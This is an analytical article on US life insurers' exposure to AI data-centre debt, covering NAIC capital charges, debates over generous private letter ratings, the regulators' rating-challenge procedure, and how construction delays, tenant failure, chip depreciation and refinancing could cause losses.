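Suppose an insurer owns $1 billion of data-centre notes and earns 1.5 percentage points more on them than it pays its annuity customers, or $15 million a year. Insurers hold more capital than the minimum, so the example assumes $4 of capital for every $1 of capital charge. It leaves out operating costs, tax, and the adjustments for the size and concentration of the whole portfolio.

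| | Rated BBB | Rated BB |
|---|---:|---:|
| Capital charge | $15.2 million | $45.4 million |
| Capital held, at four times the charge | $60.9 million | $181.5 million |
| Yearly spread | $15.0 million | $15.0 million |
| **Return on that capital** | **25%** | **8%** |

The building, the tenant and the interest payments are the same in both columns, but a rating three notches lower triples the capital the insurer must hold and cuts its return by two-thirds. To earn 25% at BB, the insurer would need the notes to yield about three percentage points more.

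Borrowers don't usually pay that much extra. DDTL 5.0 is rated five notches below DDTL 4.0 but costs CoreWeave only 2.25 points more. On the same assumptions, an insurer would earn 37% on the capital behind DDTL 4.0 and 21% on the capital behind DDTL 5.0, before any defaults. It would prefer DDTL 4.0 even if it thought both loans equally likely to be repaid, which is why an investment-grade rating is so valuable to a company that wants to borrow from insurers.

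Regulators have already accepted that the same letter rating can stand for different risks. In 2026 the NAIC adopted separate factors for collateralised loan obligations (CLOs), which are pools of company loans sold in slices (Baysinger, Campbell and colleagues, 2026, *NAIC Report*). A BB slice of a CLO now has a factor of 25.15%, more than five times that of an ordinary BB bond, while a AAA slice has a lower factor than a AAA bond. The reasoning is that a thin junior slice tends to lose either nothing or nearly everything.

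A data-centre securitisation isn't a CLO, so it stays on the ordinary capital factors, though its junior notes can be wiped out in much the same way. This treatment may change. According to St. Clair (2026), in *NAIC proposal hints at wider scrutiny of insurer investments*, life insurers were resisting a proposed change in late October to the capital rules for asset-backed securities, which include data-centre securitisations.

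### Why a private rating might be generous

Anyone can compare a public rating with the bond's yield and with other agencies' opinions, but outsiders cannot do this with a private letter rating. The NAIC will convert either kind into a designation.

Private letter ratings rose from 25% of the securities filings that the NAIC reviewed in 2023 to 42% (8,229 filings) in 2024, according to the Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025). Small and mid-sized agencies, including Egan-Jones, KBRA and Morningstar DBRS, issue more than 80% of the private ratings that insurers use. Life insurers' privately rated holdings grew from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025, according to Columbia Business School researchers cited by Institutional Investor.

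The borrower or its arranger usually chooses and pays the rating agency. A borrower can sound out several agencies and hire the one that seems likely to give the best grade, so an agency that is too strict will lose work. Public ratings involve the same conflict, but buyers there have reason to object to an inflated grade because it would mean accepting too low a yield. An insurer doesn't want to lose money on a bad loan either, but a higher grade lets it hold less capital, so both the buyer and the seller gain from a generous rating. According to NYU Stern, Colm Kelleher, the chair of the Swiss bank UBS, accused the insurance industry of "ratings arbitrage" in late 2025.

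A motive doesn't prove that private ratings are generous. An agency that regularly overrated loans would eventually have to explain the defaults, and a small agency isn't necessarily lax. Two studies have used data to examine whether private ratings are generous.

### Two attempts to measure the gap

NAIC analysts published the first study in 2024. They looked at securities that the Securities Valuation Office had graded and that later got a private letter rating, of which there were 109 in 2023. The private rating was better than the office's grade for about 97% of them, and the average improvement was 2.74 notches, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024). That is nearly the distance from BB to BBB in the example above.

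The sample was small and skewed. An insurer that already has a designation from the Securities Valuation Office has little reason to seek a private rating unless it expects a better one, so a group of securities that switched will nearly always show improvement. The study is decent evidence that insurers can get a higher grade by looking for one, but it doesn't show that the average private rating is 2.74 notches too high. It also doesn't show whether the private ratings were too generous or the Securities Valuation Office was too harsh, because the analysts compared the grades with each other and not with actual defaults.

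In May 2025 the NAIC (2025) took the study off its website for "further editorial work to clarify the analysis presented". It was concerned that people could misconstrue the information or use it inappropriately, but it didn't identify an error. The industry had pushed back against the study, and a year later no revised version had appeared, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Royal Gazette, a Bermuda newspaper. Competitors have also argued over the figures. Fitch, one of the three largest agencies, used them in its own research, and a critic quoted in The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* accused it of lacking diligence at best. Fitch replied that NAIC studies from 2022 had reached similar conclusions. I would put little weight on a number that its publisher has taken down, but nobody has published a better one from the same comparison.

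The second study, a May 2026 working paper called *Rating Without Market Discipline*, avoids the problem of comparing two opinions by looking at what later happened to the bonds. Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia used insurers' filings to see how often insurers recorded an impairment, which means writing down a bond because they no longer expect to recover its full cost. Privately rated bonds were about twice as likely to be impaired as publicly rated bonds with the same NAIC designation. The researchers converted that difference into a gap of about 2.5 to 3.3 notches, and estimated that correcting the ratings would raise life insurers' required capital by about $4 billion. In Columbia Business School's *Inflated ‘Private’ Ratings Are Masking Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (2026), they describe private ratings as "systematically more inflated and less accurate than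 public ratings".

### The agencies' and insurers' defence

Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026), who work for KBRA, wrote the most detailed reply to the Columbia paper. KBRA has a lot at stake because it sells private ratings and rated several of the data-centre deals described earlier, but some of its objections are good.

An impairment is an accounting judgement by the insurer, not a default. The Columbia researchers counted a one-dollar write-down the same as one of several million dollars, and impairments are rare, so a few cases can change the result. The data don't identify which agency rated each bond, so the study can't separate careful agencies from careless ones. KBRA's best point is that the strongest results come from debt rated below investment grade, which is only about 10% of privately rated holdings, yet the capital estimate marks down every private rating by two notches.

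This last objection matters a great deal for AI debt because insurers mostly want data-centre notes with investment-grade ratings, where the Columbia evidence is weakest. Most of the notes are also too new for problems to have appeared.

But the study also found that agencies downgraded privately rated bonds less often than public ones. If the private grades were accurate, fewer downgrades should mean fewer impairments, yet the study found more impairments. None of KBRA's seven main objections really addresses that combination. One plausible explanation is that agencies are slow to revise grades that few people can see, which would be a particular problem for a building project whose prospects change from month to month.

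KBRA also argues that the sums are small, since an extra $4 billion is about 0.6% of the industry's surplus. That is reassuring about the industry as a whole, but the effect on an insurer with a lot of the debt could be much larger. The invented insurer from earlier, with $70 million of surplus, moved $200 million into private loans. If those loans were rated BBB but should have been rated BB, its charge would rise by $6 million. To hold capital at four times the charge, it would need another $24 million, about a third of its surplus.

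In a separate defence, KBRA says that a higher capital charge is not a credit loss. The insurer in this example still owns the same loans and may collect every payment, but it has less room to absorb losses than its accounts suggested, which is a milder problem. KBRA also says it uses the same methods for private and public ratings. If true, this would answer a charge of double standards, but it wouldn't settle whether those methods work for a new kind of asset.

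Insurers have been less combative than the agencies. In August a representative of the American Council of Life Insurers told regulators that the council supported a proposed process for vetting rating agencies, according to the NAIC's *Invested Assets (E) Task Force August 13, 2026, Minutes* (2026). Private-placement investors asked for a say before regulators act against an agency, because a change could affect the capital of every insurer that relied on its ratings. Fitch suggested copying European bank supervisors, who compare each agency's three-year default rates with a benchmark for each grade. I think that is the right test for ratings in general, but it will be of little use for data-centre debt until some of that debt has been through a few bad years.

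### The NAIC's review of data centres

In June 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the NAIC was examining the ratings on insurers' data-centre holdings. Many of the projects had investment-grade ratings while still under construction, as Lucas recounts, and most of those ratings were private.

According to one of the newspaper's sources, the review would look at the tenants' credit, the exit clauses in their leases, and the builders' records of delays and cost overruns. These are sensible checks because each can reveal a risk to the rent that noteholders rely on. A weak tenant may stop paying, and even a strong one may have a right to leave, or may never have to start paying if the builder is late.

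The NAIC told the newspaper only that its Securities Valuation Office reviews many kinds of investment, "including data centers, as part of its ongoing work" (quoted in PropertyCasualty360's *Insurance data center capital triggers regulatory review*, 2026). It doesn't appear to have published any findings by early December. The review is good evidence that regulators consider the ratings worth checking, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong.

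### How regulators can reject a rating

Until recently the NAIC had to accept an eligible agency's rating even if its own analysts thought it absurd. In November 2024 regulators adopted a process for challenging ratings, to start on 1 January 2026. NAIC staff can only flag a rating and argue against it, and state regulators make the decision. News reports often wrongly describe this as a power for the NAIC to override ratings. Sonnichsen and colleagues set out the nine-step procedure, slightly condensed here.

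1. A state regulator or an analyst at the Securities Valuation Office identifies a security whose rating looks unreasonable.
2. The office's credit committee considers it. If the committee agrees, it places the security under review and asks every insurer that holds it for information. They have 45 days to reply and can get 45 more.
3. The office does a full analysis, sends the insurer a written summary and discusses it. The insurer can bring in the issuer or the rating agency.
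4. The committee decides on its own designation. It can go further only if the agency's rating differs by at least three notches.
5. A group of state regulators hears from the office and the insurer, and then votes in private.
6. If the group rejects the rating, the NAIC stops using it. Another eligible agency's rating can replace it. If there isn't one, the office's designation applies.

The office must publish an anonymised summary within 45 days of a rejection. In a later year, the insurer can ask regulators to reinstate the rating.

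Lucas and others give the threshold as more than three notches, but the NAIC's wording is "at least three". Only the NAIC's wording allows a challenge in cases like the worked example, where BBB and BB are exactly three notches apart. Under either version, the office cannot use this procedure to challenge a gap of two notches. If an agency rates $1 billion of notes BBB and the office thinks they deserve BB+, the insurer keeps a charge of $15.2 million instead of $31.5 million. The 2.74-notch average in the withdrawn study suggests that many disputed ratings would fall close to the threshold.

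NAIC staff expect regulators to use the procedure very rarely, in "only the most egregious circumstances". A high threshold has some merit, since two competent analysts can easily differ by a notch or two, and insurers couldn't plan if regulators reopened every disagreement of that size. The replacement rule seems harder to defend, because a borrower with a second generous rating would lose nothing when regulators rejected the first.

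The threat of the procedure may have had some effect while it was still a proposal. Some insurers were already avoiding debt rated by smaller agencies, according to *NAIC proposal sees insurers snub debt rated by smaller agencies*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net. Bankers complained that some companies were finding it much harder to raise money.

### Whether anyone has used it on a data centre

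There is no public sign that regulators have rejected a rating on data-centre debt, or on anything else. *Treasury meets with life insurers to discuss private credit*, an American Banker report on a meeting in May, said that the NAIC had not yet processed any rating challenges. No report of a later challenge has surfaced.

The 1 January date is somewhat misleading, because the procedure needed new software. In June, KBRA still described the procedure's implementation as delayed. Then hackers got into some of the NAIC's systems, several agencies paused their data feeds, and from 18 June the NAIC stopped assigning designations based on agency ratings. The feeds were back by 6 August. A week later the NAIC confirmed that the basic system for challenging ratings was working, but the Securities Valuation Office had a significant backlog, which it hoped to clear by the end of the year.

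If the office had opened a case in mid-August, insurers could have taken until mid-November just to supply documents. The analysis, the hearing and the vote would come after that, and the public summary could follow 45 days later without naming the security. The lack of a known case by early December is therefore very weak evidence of what the office thinks of data-centre ratings.

Staffing is a longer-lasting limit. American Banker reports that 30 analysts review individual transactions, and the 8,229 private letters filed in 2024 would come to about 274 each. FactSet's *Almost one fifth of insurer held private securities are not rated* (2026) reports that 19.7% of all filings with the office were unresolved at the end of 2025. The NAIC nevertheless cited its ability to challenge private ratings when it defended state regulation to Senator Elizabeth Warren in September, according to Claims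 Journal's *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (2026). The procedure for those challenges had been workable for only a few weeks at that point.

### An unfinished building with a strong tenant

A rating is hardest to justify when the debt depends on a building that doesn't exist yet. Suppose a developer sells $1 billion of five-year notes to build a campus. A hyperscaler rated AA- has signed a 15-year lease, but it pays no rent until the campus is ready and can cancel if the developer is more than a year late. Nobody guarantees that the developer will finish. An agency gives the notes a private rating of BBB, five notches below the tenant's. The tenant's credit doesn't protect noteholders if the campus is never finished, so the rating may be less cautious than that gap suggests.

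Suppose the tenant has a 0.5% chance of defaulting within five years, and the developer has a 5% chance of missing the final deadline. The chance that the expected rent fails to arrive is then about 5.5%. Even a tenant that could never default would only reduce this to 5%, because nearly all the risk comes from the developer. Over five years, BBB companies have historically defaulted at a rate of somewhat under 2%, and BB companies at roughly 6% or 7%, so on these invented numbers the notes look much more like BB. For the notes to deserve BBB, the developer's chance of missing the deadline could be no more than about one in 70, which is hard to achieve on a large building project that also needs a new power supply.

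A rating that assumes the tenant would wait for a late building, or be replaced if it left, is a forecast of demand for AI computing in several years' time and has little to do with the tenant's own AA- rating. In 2026 the assumption seems likely to hold, because a hyperscaler that is short of computing capacity would probably wait, and another company might take its place if it didn't.

Some unfinished campuses deserve a high grade. S&P rated the Hyperion bonds A+ before the campus was built, but Meta had taken on most of the construction risk through its promises on rent and cost overruns. The invented notes have no such terms. They resemble the junk-rated deals that Clifford Chance describes, in which the hyperscaler's support begins only when rent payments start. An investment-grade private letter rating for notes on similar terms would be hard to explain, and the NAIC's review ought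 to find such ratings.

If the Securities Valuation Office assessed the notes at BB, that would be just low enough for it to take the case to state regulators. But it would need to know how construction was going. Since 2024, insurers have had to file a report explaining each private rating, and the NAIC later set a deadline of 90 days after each annual update or change of rating. If the agency updates its rating in January and construction falls badly behind in February, the next report might not arrive until April of the following year, unless the agency revises the rating sooner.

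## How the debt could lose money

Falling prices, downgrades and missed payments each affect an insurer differently, though news about AI debt tends not to distinguish between them. For example, an insurer can still collect every dollar it expected from a bond whose price has fallen by a fifth.

### Price falls, downgrades and unpaid debts

Suppose an insurer buys $100 million of ten-year data-centre notes that pay 6% a year, and plans to hold them to maturity. If investors start demanding 8% on similar notes, the market price drops to about $87 million. The insurer's accounts still show about $100 million, and it still receives $6 million a year and $100 million at the end, so it loses money only if it sells. The price could also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, because a rise in US Treasury yields lowers the price of every fixed-rate bond. Those yields rose significantly between the Federal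 Reserve's spring and autumn reports, according to 樊.

A downgrade means a rating agency now considers default more likely. The payments stay the same, but the insurer has to hold more capital against the notes. The notes' value in the insurer's accounts usually doesn't change unless they fall to the NAIC's lowest designation, which is for bonds in or near default. A life insurer then has to carry them at market price if that is below cost.

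The insurer takes a real loss when the borrower doesn't repay in full. It must recognise the loss once it concludes that it probably won't collect everything, and for an ordinary bond it then writes the value down to the market price. A decline that built up over a year can therefore appear in the accounts in a single quarter. The final loss depends on how much the insurer recovers. If it gets back $60 million of the $100 million it lent, it has lost $40 million and some interest.

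CoreWeave's bonds are the best recent example of a price fall. In mid-October the yield on bonds it sold in April passed 16%, and its shares fell more than 15% in a day, according to Reuters' *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026). The annual cost of insuring its debt against default reached about 1,000 basis points, or 10% of the amount insured. Reuters converted that to a nearly 63% chance of default within five years, up from about 30% a year earlier. On 25 November the cost hit a record 1,314 basis points, which Prior (2026), in *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Credit Default Swaps Signal 68% Default Risk*, presented as a 68% risk of default.

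These percentages depend on a guess about how much of the debt would be recovered after a default. A seller who charges 13.14% a year for the insurance and expects 40% to be recovered breaks even if the chance of default is about 20% a year, or two in three over five years. If only 20% were recovered, the same price would imply a five-year chance of about 56%. Applying the 40% assumption to October's price gives a five-year chance of 57%, so Reuters must have used a higher recovery rate. Sellers also want a profit for taking the risk, so the true chance of default is lower than the price suggests. Investors clearly think CoreWeave might fail, but the evidence doesn't support a figure nearly as precise as 68%.

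The insurance covers CoreWeave's own debt. Lenders to the subsidiary behind DDTL 4.0 could be repaid even if CoreWeave went bankrupt, as long as someone kept the chips running for Meta. A bankruptcy court would have good reason to keep a profitable contract going, so if CoreWeave failed, these lenders would probably face delay and legal costs, with a smaller chance of a large loss.

### Late buildings and missing power

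Construction delays mainly threaten construction loans and bonds sold before a campus is finished. On a $1 billion loan at 6.4%, interest costs about $5.3 million a month whether or not the tenant has moved in. Developers usually borrow extra to cover interest during the work, so a delay of a few months draws on that reserve without causing a default. A longer delay can exhaust the reserve or let the tenant cancel the lease, and the lender may then have to pay to finish the building.

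The best protection for lenders is a strong company's unconditional promise to pay, such as the one Meta gave at Hyperion. Without one, lenders rely on fixed-price building contracts, the owners' money and the tenant's willingness to wait.

A finished data centre also needs electricity. In November 2025 Bloomberg reported that two new data centres in Santa Clara, California, could stand empty for years because the local utility couldn't supply enough power. Lenders can insist on a signed power agreement before they release money, but utilities rarely compensate them in full for delays.

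Delays are common enough. CoreWeave cut its 2025 revenue forecast that same month because an outside developer was late with a site. In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that Oracle had pushed back some campuses for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028, which Oracle denied. The Bank of England named uncertainty over the pace of data-centre development as one cause of volatile asset prices in 2026. None of this is evidence that a lender lost money. CoreWeave lost revenue for a while, and its customer had to wait.

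### Tenants that leave or fail

Lease-backed bonds and securitisations could lose money if a tenant leaves. A long lease that the tenant cannot end early protects lenders while the tenant is solvent, but much less if the tenant goes bankrupt. US bankruptcy law lets a bankrupt company abandon a lease and caps the landlord's claim for lost rent at the greater of one year's rent or 15% of the remaining term, with the latter limited to three years.

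If a tenant paying $120 million a year fails with 12 years left on its lease, $1.44 billion of future rent is outstanding, but the landlord can claim only 1.8 years' rent, or $216 million, plus any rent already overdue. If creditors recover 40% of their claims, the landlord gets about $86 million of that $216 million. The rest of the lost rent has to be made up by a new tenant or a sale. A bondholder who had lent the same company $1.44 billion could claim all of it. Bonds backed by a lease are therefore similar to the tenant's own bonds only while the tenant is healthy.

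Meta is unlikely to fail. OpenAI is a much weaker tenant, though Oracle owes the rent on the Texas and Wisconsin campuses. OpenAI put its annualised revenue at more than $20 billion at the end of 2025. Its $300 billion contract with Oracle reportedly runs for about five years, or about $60 billion a year, so its revenue would have to triple to cover that contract alone, before staff and other suppliers. Its revenue has probably grown a lot in the year since, and investors have covered the gap so far. If they stopped, Oracle would still owe the rent.

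Financially strong tenants also change their plans. In February 2025 analysts at TD Cowen, an investment bank, reported that Microsoft had dropped leases with at least two data-centre operators. Demand soon recovered, so the operators had a good chance of finding other customers. If several hyperscalers had cut back at the same time, the operators would have found it much harder to fill those buildings.

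### Chips that age faster than the loan

Falling chip values threaten chip-backed loans mainly if the customer stops paying. The customer's payments repay the loan, and without them the lender has to rent out or sell used equipment that has lost value.

The table follows an invented $85 million loan against chips that cost $100 million. The borrower repays $17 million of principal a year. Each of the last three columns assumes a different rate at which the chips lose value.

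| End of year | Loan still owed, $ million | Chips lose 20% a year | Chips lose 35% a year | Chips lose 50% a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 68 | 80 | 65 | 50 |
| 2 | 51 | 64 | 42 | 25 |
| 3 | 34 | 51 | 27 | 13 |
| 4 | 17 | 41 | 18 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 33 | 12 | 3 |

If the chips lose 20% of their value each year, they are always worth more than the outstanding loan. At 35%, a lender that seized them after two years would fall $9 million short, and at 50% it would fall $26 million short, losing about half of what it was owed. Steady repayment limits the damage, since little money is at risk by the fourth year even at 50%. If the borrower had paid only interest, it would still owe $85 million after three years, when the chips would be worth between $13 million and $51 million.

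AI hardware is useful for only four to six years, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026), a digest of research on AI financing. CoreWeave spreads the cost of its chips over six years, while Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers from six years to five in 2025, partly because AI was developing so quickly. Using a longer accounting life raises reported annual profits without making old chips easier to rent out.

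Rental prices are better evidence. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, rented for as much as $8 an hour that year and around $2 by late 2025. That two-year fall matches the table's 50% column, but the $8 was a shortage price that few customers with long contracts paid. Rents on one-year contracts then rose from about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. CoreWeave also said in late 2025 that a customer had renewed a contract for more than 10,000 H100s at within 5% of the original price. So the oldest of these chips have kept their value better than a simple depreciation schedule suggests, but computing was scarce at the time, and what they would fetch in a glut is unknown.

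Some lenders have another protection, because chip makers often guarantee what the chips will be worth at the end of a loan, according to the Fed. The guarantee helps if one borrower fails or a chip ages unusually fast. It is less reliable if demand collapses everywhere, because the chip maker would owe money on its guarantees just as its own sales fell.

### Debt that needs a new lender

Borrowers usually plan to repay construction loans and securitisations with new debt, so they can have trouble repaying even if the building is full and the tenant pays on time.

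A hypothetical finished campus has a 15-year lease, rent of $120 million a year and a $1 billion construction loan about to mature. If a new lender wants rent to equal 1.14 times the annual debt payments, the average ratio on Oracle's Michigan bonds, the campus can support payments of about $105 million a year. At 6% interest, those payments would repay a new 15-year loan of $1.02 billion, enough to pay off the old one. At 9%, they would repay only $850 million, and the owner would have to find the other $150 million.

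If the owner can't refinance the loan when it comes due, the lender may extend it. This can be sensible, since a campus with a paying tenant is good collateral, and the lender may lose nothing. But an insurer that expected its money back after five years might need it to pay annuity holders.

Events in autumn 2026 suggest how refinancing can get stuck. Nebius, a neocloud, took a 364-day loan from Citigroup as a bridge while the junk-bond market was on hold ahead of the US midterm elections, according to Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026). The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets* reports that CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner developing a data centre for Meta, had to offer investors large concessions to get financing, even with Meta as the eventual tenant. Private lenders also had less room to step in. 樊 reports that the share prices of business development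 companies had fallen, and that private credit funds were still limiting withdrawals while more money left than arrived.

CoreWeave fared better in December, when lenders offered almost twice what it sought for its latest Meta-backed loan. Burns (2026), in *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks*, had reported in October that analysts thought heavily indebted neoclouds had other ways to raise money, and they were right about CoreWeave. Borrowers could still raise new money, but at a higher cost, and mostly if they could pledge a contract with a strong customer.

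### What has gone wrong so far

By early December, the recorded trouble was mostly in prices and borrowing terms. CoreWeave's bonds fell heavily in mid-October and again on 22 October. Phillips and Peck (2026) wrote in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* that investors regarded the company as an early warning for AI investments generally. Campbell reported in *Jane Street-Linked Data Center Debt Sours* that debt from another deal lost favour despite its connection to a rich trading firm. "Sours" does not necessarily mean that the borrower missed a payment.

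In 2026, developers and neoclouds also sold $37 billion of junk-rated bonds for US data centres, nearly half of all data-centre bonds that year and over four times the 2025 total, according to MATR's *Nearly 50% Of 2026 Data Center Bonds Are Junk Bonds. Here’s Why* (2026), which summarises a *Forbes* story. Buyers know these bonds are risky and demand higher interest in return. The extra yield on investment-grade corporate bonds changed little after the Fed's spring report, while the extra yield on junk bonds rose slightly.

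A default or downgrade in private credit could easily go unreported to the public. A lender can postpone a payment, or let the borrower add unpaid interest to the debt, without announcing it. A rating agency can downgrade a private letter rating and tell only the issuer and the investors. Public reports of defaults and downgrades are therefore a better measure of trouble in public bonds than in the private loans that set insurers apart.

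### Why the losses could arrive together

A lender that spreads its money across many borrowers expects a few to default while the rest pay. Suppose an insurer makes 20 loans of $10 million, each with a 5% chance of default. If the borrowers default independently, the chance that five or more default is about one in 400. If all 20 borrowers rent to the same tenant and depend entirely on its rent, the chance that all of them default is one in 20. The average number of defaults is one in either case, but a very large loss is far more likely when the loans depend on a single tenant.

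AI debt is closer to the second case than a list of borrowers suggests. The $14 billion Michigan bond and the $38 billion Vantage loan, $52 billion in total, both depend on rent from Oracle. Hyperion's bonds, DDTL 4.0 and CoreWeave's December loan total about $40 billion, excluding Meta's own bonds, and depend at least partly on Meta.

The risk from concentration depends heavily on the tenant. Insurers with concentrated holdings of Meta-backed debt are heavily exposed to one company, but a very profitable one. Concentration in OpenAI, directly or through Oracle, is riskier because OpenAI still needs investors' money.

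Investments that depend on different tenants could also lose money together. If businesses decided that they needed much less AI, weak tenants would lose revenue, far more used chips would be up for sale, empty buildings would be hard to let, and lenders would refuse to refinance. An insurer with a chip loan in North Dakota and a securitisation in Virginia could lose on both, though they share no tenant, landlord or lender. The protections would also weaken, because most of them depend on someone else still wanting the chips or the building.

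A construction or power delay, such as a late substation, usually affects one campus. When many campuses are late, computing becomes scarcer, which makes the finished ones more valuable. An insurer that lends to both finished and unfinished projects would therefore have some protection against delays, but hardly any against a collapse in demand.

### Circular financing and the $3 trillion

Circular financing can make demand look stronger than it is. For example, a chip maker might invest $10 billion in an AI laboratory. The laboratory spends the money on computing from a neocloud, which uses it to buy chips from the same chip maker. The three companies would then report an investment and two sets of sales before any outside customer had paid for anything. Such financing can also be a reasonable way to help a promising customer grow. The ECB warned in November that it was "making intrinsic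 demand hard to gauge", which is a problem for any lender trying to forecast rent.

According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026), the Fed concluded from these links that large technology companies may absorb losses from the weaker companies they support, and that their own exposure is therefore larger than their balance sheets suggest. Such support would reduce the risk for lenders to developers and neoclouds but increase it for holders of hyperscalers' ordinary bonds. An insurer that owns both kinds of debt has partly moved the risk from one holding to another, though it is still better off as long as the hyperscaler can afford the loss.

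How well a large company's support protects lenders also depends on the form it takes. A lease or guarantee obliges the company to pay, but owning shares in the borrower does not. For example, a chip maker that owns 10% of a failing neocloud will probably write off its stake and leave lenders with the losses if a rescue would cost more than the stake is worth.

The Fed estimates that the seven companies have more than $3 trillion in leases not yet begun, guarantees and other commitments, excluding their own debt. These commitments have grown faster than that debt. EconoTimes reports that Barr warned they could magnify losses if investments fall in value.

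Part of the $3 trillion in commitments is ordinary future spending. A company that signs a 15-year lease expects to use the building for 15 years if demand holds up. The danger is that it can't cut these costs if its revenue falls. Developers' lenders asked for leases that tenants couldn't leave in a slump, because a lease without that restriction would be poor security. The commitments therefore protect insurers' bonds that depend on the rent but weaken those that the tenants issued. The $3 trillion total doesn't show the net effect.

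### The telecom bust of 2000 to 2002

In the late 1990s, telephone and internet companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, expecting internet traffic to grow faster than it did. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent customers the money to buy their products. When the borrowers could no longer issue new debt, many of them failed. According to 樊, the Fed compares the data-centre boom with this period and thinks investment may soon outpace that of the 1990s.

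About 10% of US junk bonds by value defaulted in 2001 and about 13% in 2002, according to the economist Edward Altman, and telecom companies were among the largest failures. Defaulted bonds recovered roughly 25 cents on the dollar. An investor with a broad mix of junk bonds would have lost about 16% of the original investment to defaults over the two years, before counting interest. An investor concentrated in telecoms would have lost much more. Global Crossing spent billions of dollars on an undersea network, went bankrupt in January 2002 and sold control for $250 million.

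Investment-grade bonds did far better. Fewer than 1% of investment-grade companies defaulted in 2002, but WorldCom was one of them. It held an investment-grade rating until May 2002 and filed for bankruptcy that July with about $41 billion of debt. Its bondholders eventually recovered about 36 cents on the dollar. WorldCom had hidden billions of dollars of costs, so its ratings were based on false accounts. An insurer that bought the bonds because of the rating still lost money.

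This history supports some of the worry about AI debt. Developers are again building ahead of demand, suppliers are again supporting their customers, and many borrowers depend on refinancing. CoreWeave, which has more than $50 billion of debt and leases and no profits, resembles the telecom borrowers of 2000.

The comparison with the failed telecom companies doesn't hold for the biggest spenders, the hyperscalers. They paid for most of their building out of profits until 2026, and those profits come from advertising, software and ordinary cloud services. Few of the telecom companies had income from another business to pay their debts. A slump could cost Meta or Microsoft a lot of money without causing either to miss a debt payment.

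AI debt is riskier than telecom debt was in one respect, which is how long the assets last. Much of the fibre lay unused in 2002, but it lasted for decades and later owners eventually filled it, so a lender could sell to a buyer who was willing to wait. AI chips will be old in five years, so nobody will pay much for them in the hope that demand returns. Lenders should recover more from data-centre buildings and their power connections, which last longer. In a comparable bust, hyperscalers' bonds would probably default much less often than telecom bonds did, but lenders to neoclouds might recover even less than 25 cents on the dollar if they had to rely on old chips alone.

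### The case that demand will be enough

People who expect few losses can point to customers who want more computing than anyone can supply. CoreWeave and Nebius both said so in November, according to *CoreWeave's Demand is There, $41.6B of Corporate Debt Remains* (Sirois, 2026). CoreWeave also beat analysts' forecasts for the quarter and raised its own forecast for the year (Wheatley, 2026, *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*).

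AI companies are also earning more money from outside the industry. Anthropic, one of the largest AI laboratories, said its annualised revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to about $9 billion at the end, and passed $30 billion in April 2026. Its customers are mostly businesses paying to use its models, so this revenue is much better evidence of real demand than a neocloud's order book, and circular financing can't easily explain growth on that scale.

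If demand stays this strong, most causes of default become manageable. Other companies would replace a tenant that leaves, pay for used chips, and wait for a building that is late. Hyperscalers could repay their lenders from other income even if demand fell.

Demand protects lenders less when the borrower must keep borrowing. A company can have more orders than it can fill and still run out of money while building the capacity to fill them. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt reached its record 15 days after the company raised its forecast. If CoreWeave had to refinance $10 billion of 9% debt at 16%, it would pay another $700 million a year in interest without selling any more computing.

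The contracts behind much of the debt last longer than anyone can forecast demand. Strong sales in November 2026 are good evidence about demand in 2027, for which CoreWeave is nearly sold out, but much weaker evidence about 2031, when a five-year loan made this year falls due, and weaker still about 2033, when Meta can first leave Hyperion.

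## Whether losses would reach policyholders

If demand falls short and an insurer loses money on its AI debt, its owners bear the loss before its policyholders do. A small loss comes out of the year's earnings. The invented insurer with $1,000 million of assets makes $9.8 million a year before tax, so a $5 million write-down would about halve its profit without reducing its $70 million of surplus. A bigger loss cuts into surplus, which is ultimately the shareholders' money. Some insurers have also sold surplus notes, bonds that rank behind policyholders' claims and whose buyers can also lose money. The parent company may add capital to keep the insurer going, but it usually has no legal duty to do so.

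If an insurer fails, a court-appointed receiver uses its remaining assets to pay policyholders, who rank ahead of ordinary lenders and shareholders. Guaranty associations make up most of any shortfall, up to a limit for each policyholder, who bears any remaining loss.

Cautious reserves can give policyholders some protection. In *Shifting landscapes*, the Bank for International Settlements explains that an insurer's reserves reflect the expected present value of its policies, and that regulators may require more. An insurer that reports no surplus may still be able to pay every policyholder if the assumptions behind its reserves are cautious, but if they are too optimistic, its reported surplus is overstated.

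### How much surplus the losses could use up

The basic sum needs only two numbers:

Loss as a share of surplus = (AI debt ÷ surplus) × loss rate

The loss rate is the share of the money lent that the insurer never gets back. The table applies the formula to an insurer whose AI debt equals 20% of its surplus and to one whose AI debt equals 105%. The second figure is the one the reposted Barclays research gives for Athene's digital infrastructure.

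| AI debt as a share of surplus | 5% loss rate | 20% loss rate | 50% loss rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 1% of surplus | 4% | 10% |
| 105% | 5.25% of surplus | 21% | 52.5% |

If lenders recover 40% of what defaulting borrowers owe, a 20% loss rate means a third of the debt has defaulted, and a 50% loss rate means five-sixths has. The broad junk-bond market lost about 16% in the telecom bust, so 20% would be a very bad result for a portfolio with a lot of Meta-backed debt. A 50% loss is plausible for loans to weak neoclouds, but hard to imagine for a portfolio of mostly investment-grade debt unless a hyperscaler failed.

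The formula leaves out several things that would help the insurer absorb a loss. The insurer would pay less tax if it had profits to set the loss against, and it would keep earning money from its other investments. The hypothetical insurer with AI debt at 105% of surplus would lose $14.7 million at a 20% loss rate, about a year and a half of its pre-tax profit. US insurers also keep a separate reserve for credit losses on their investments, and outside investors in a sidecar would bear part of any loss on the assets the sidecar holds.

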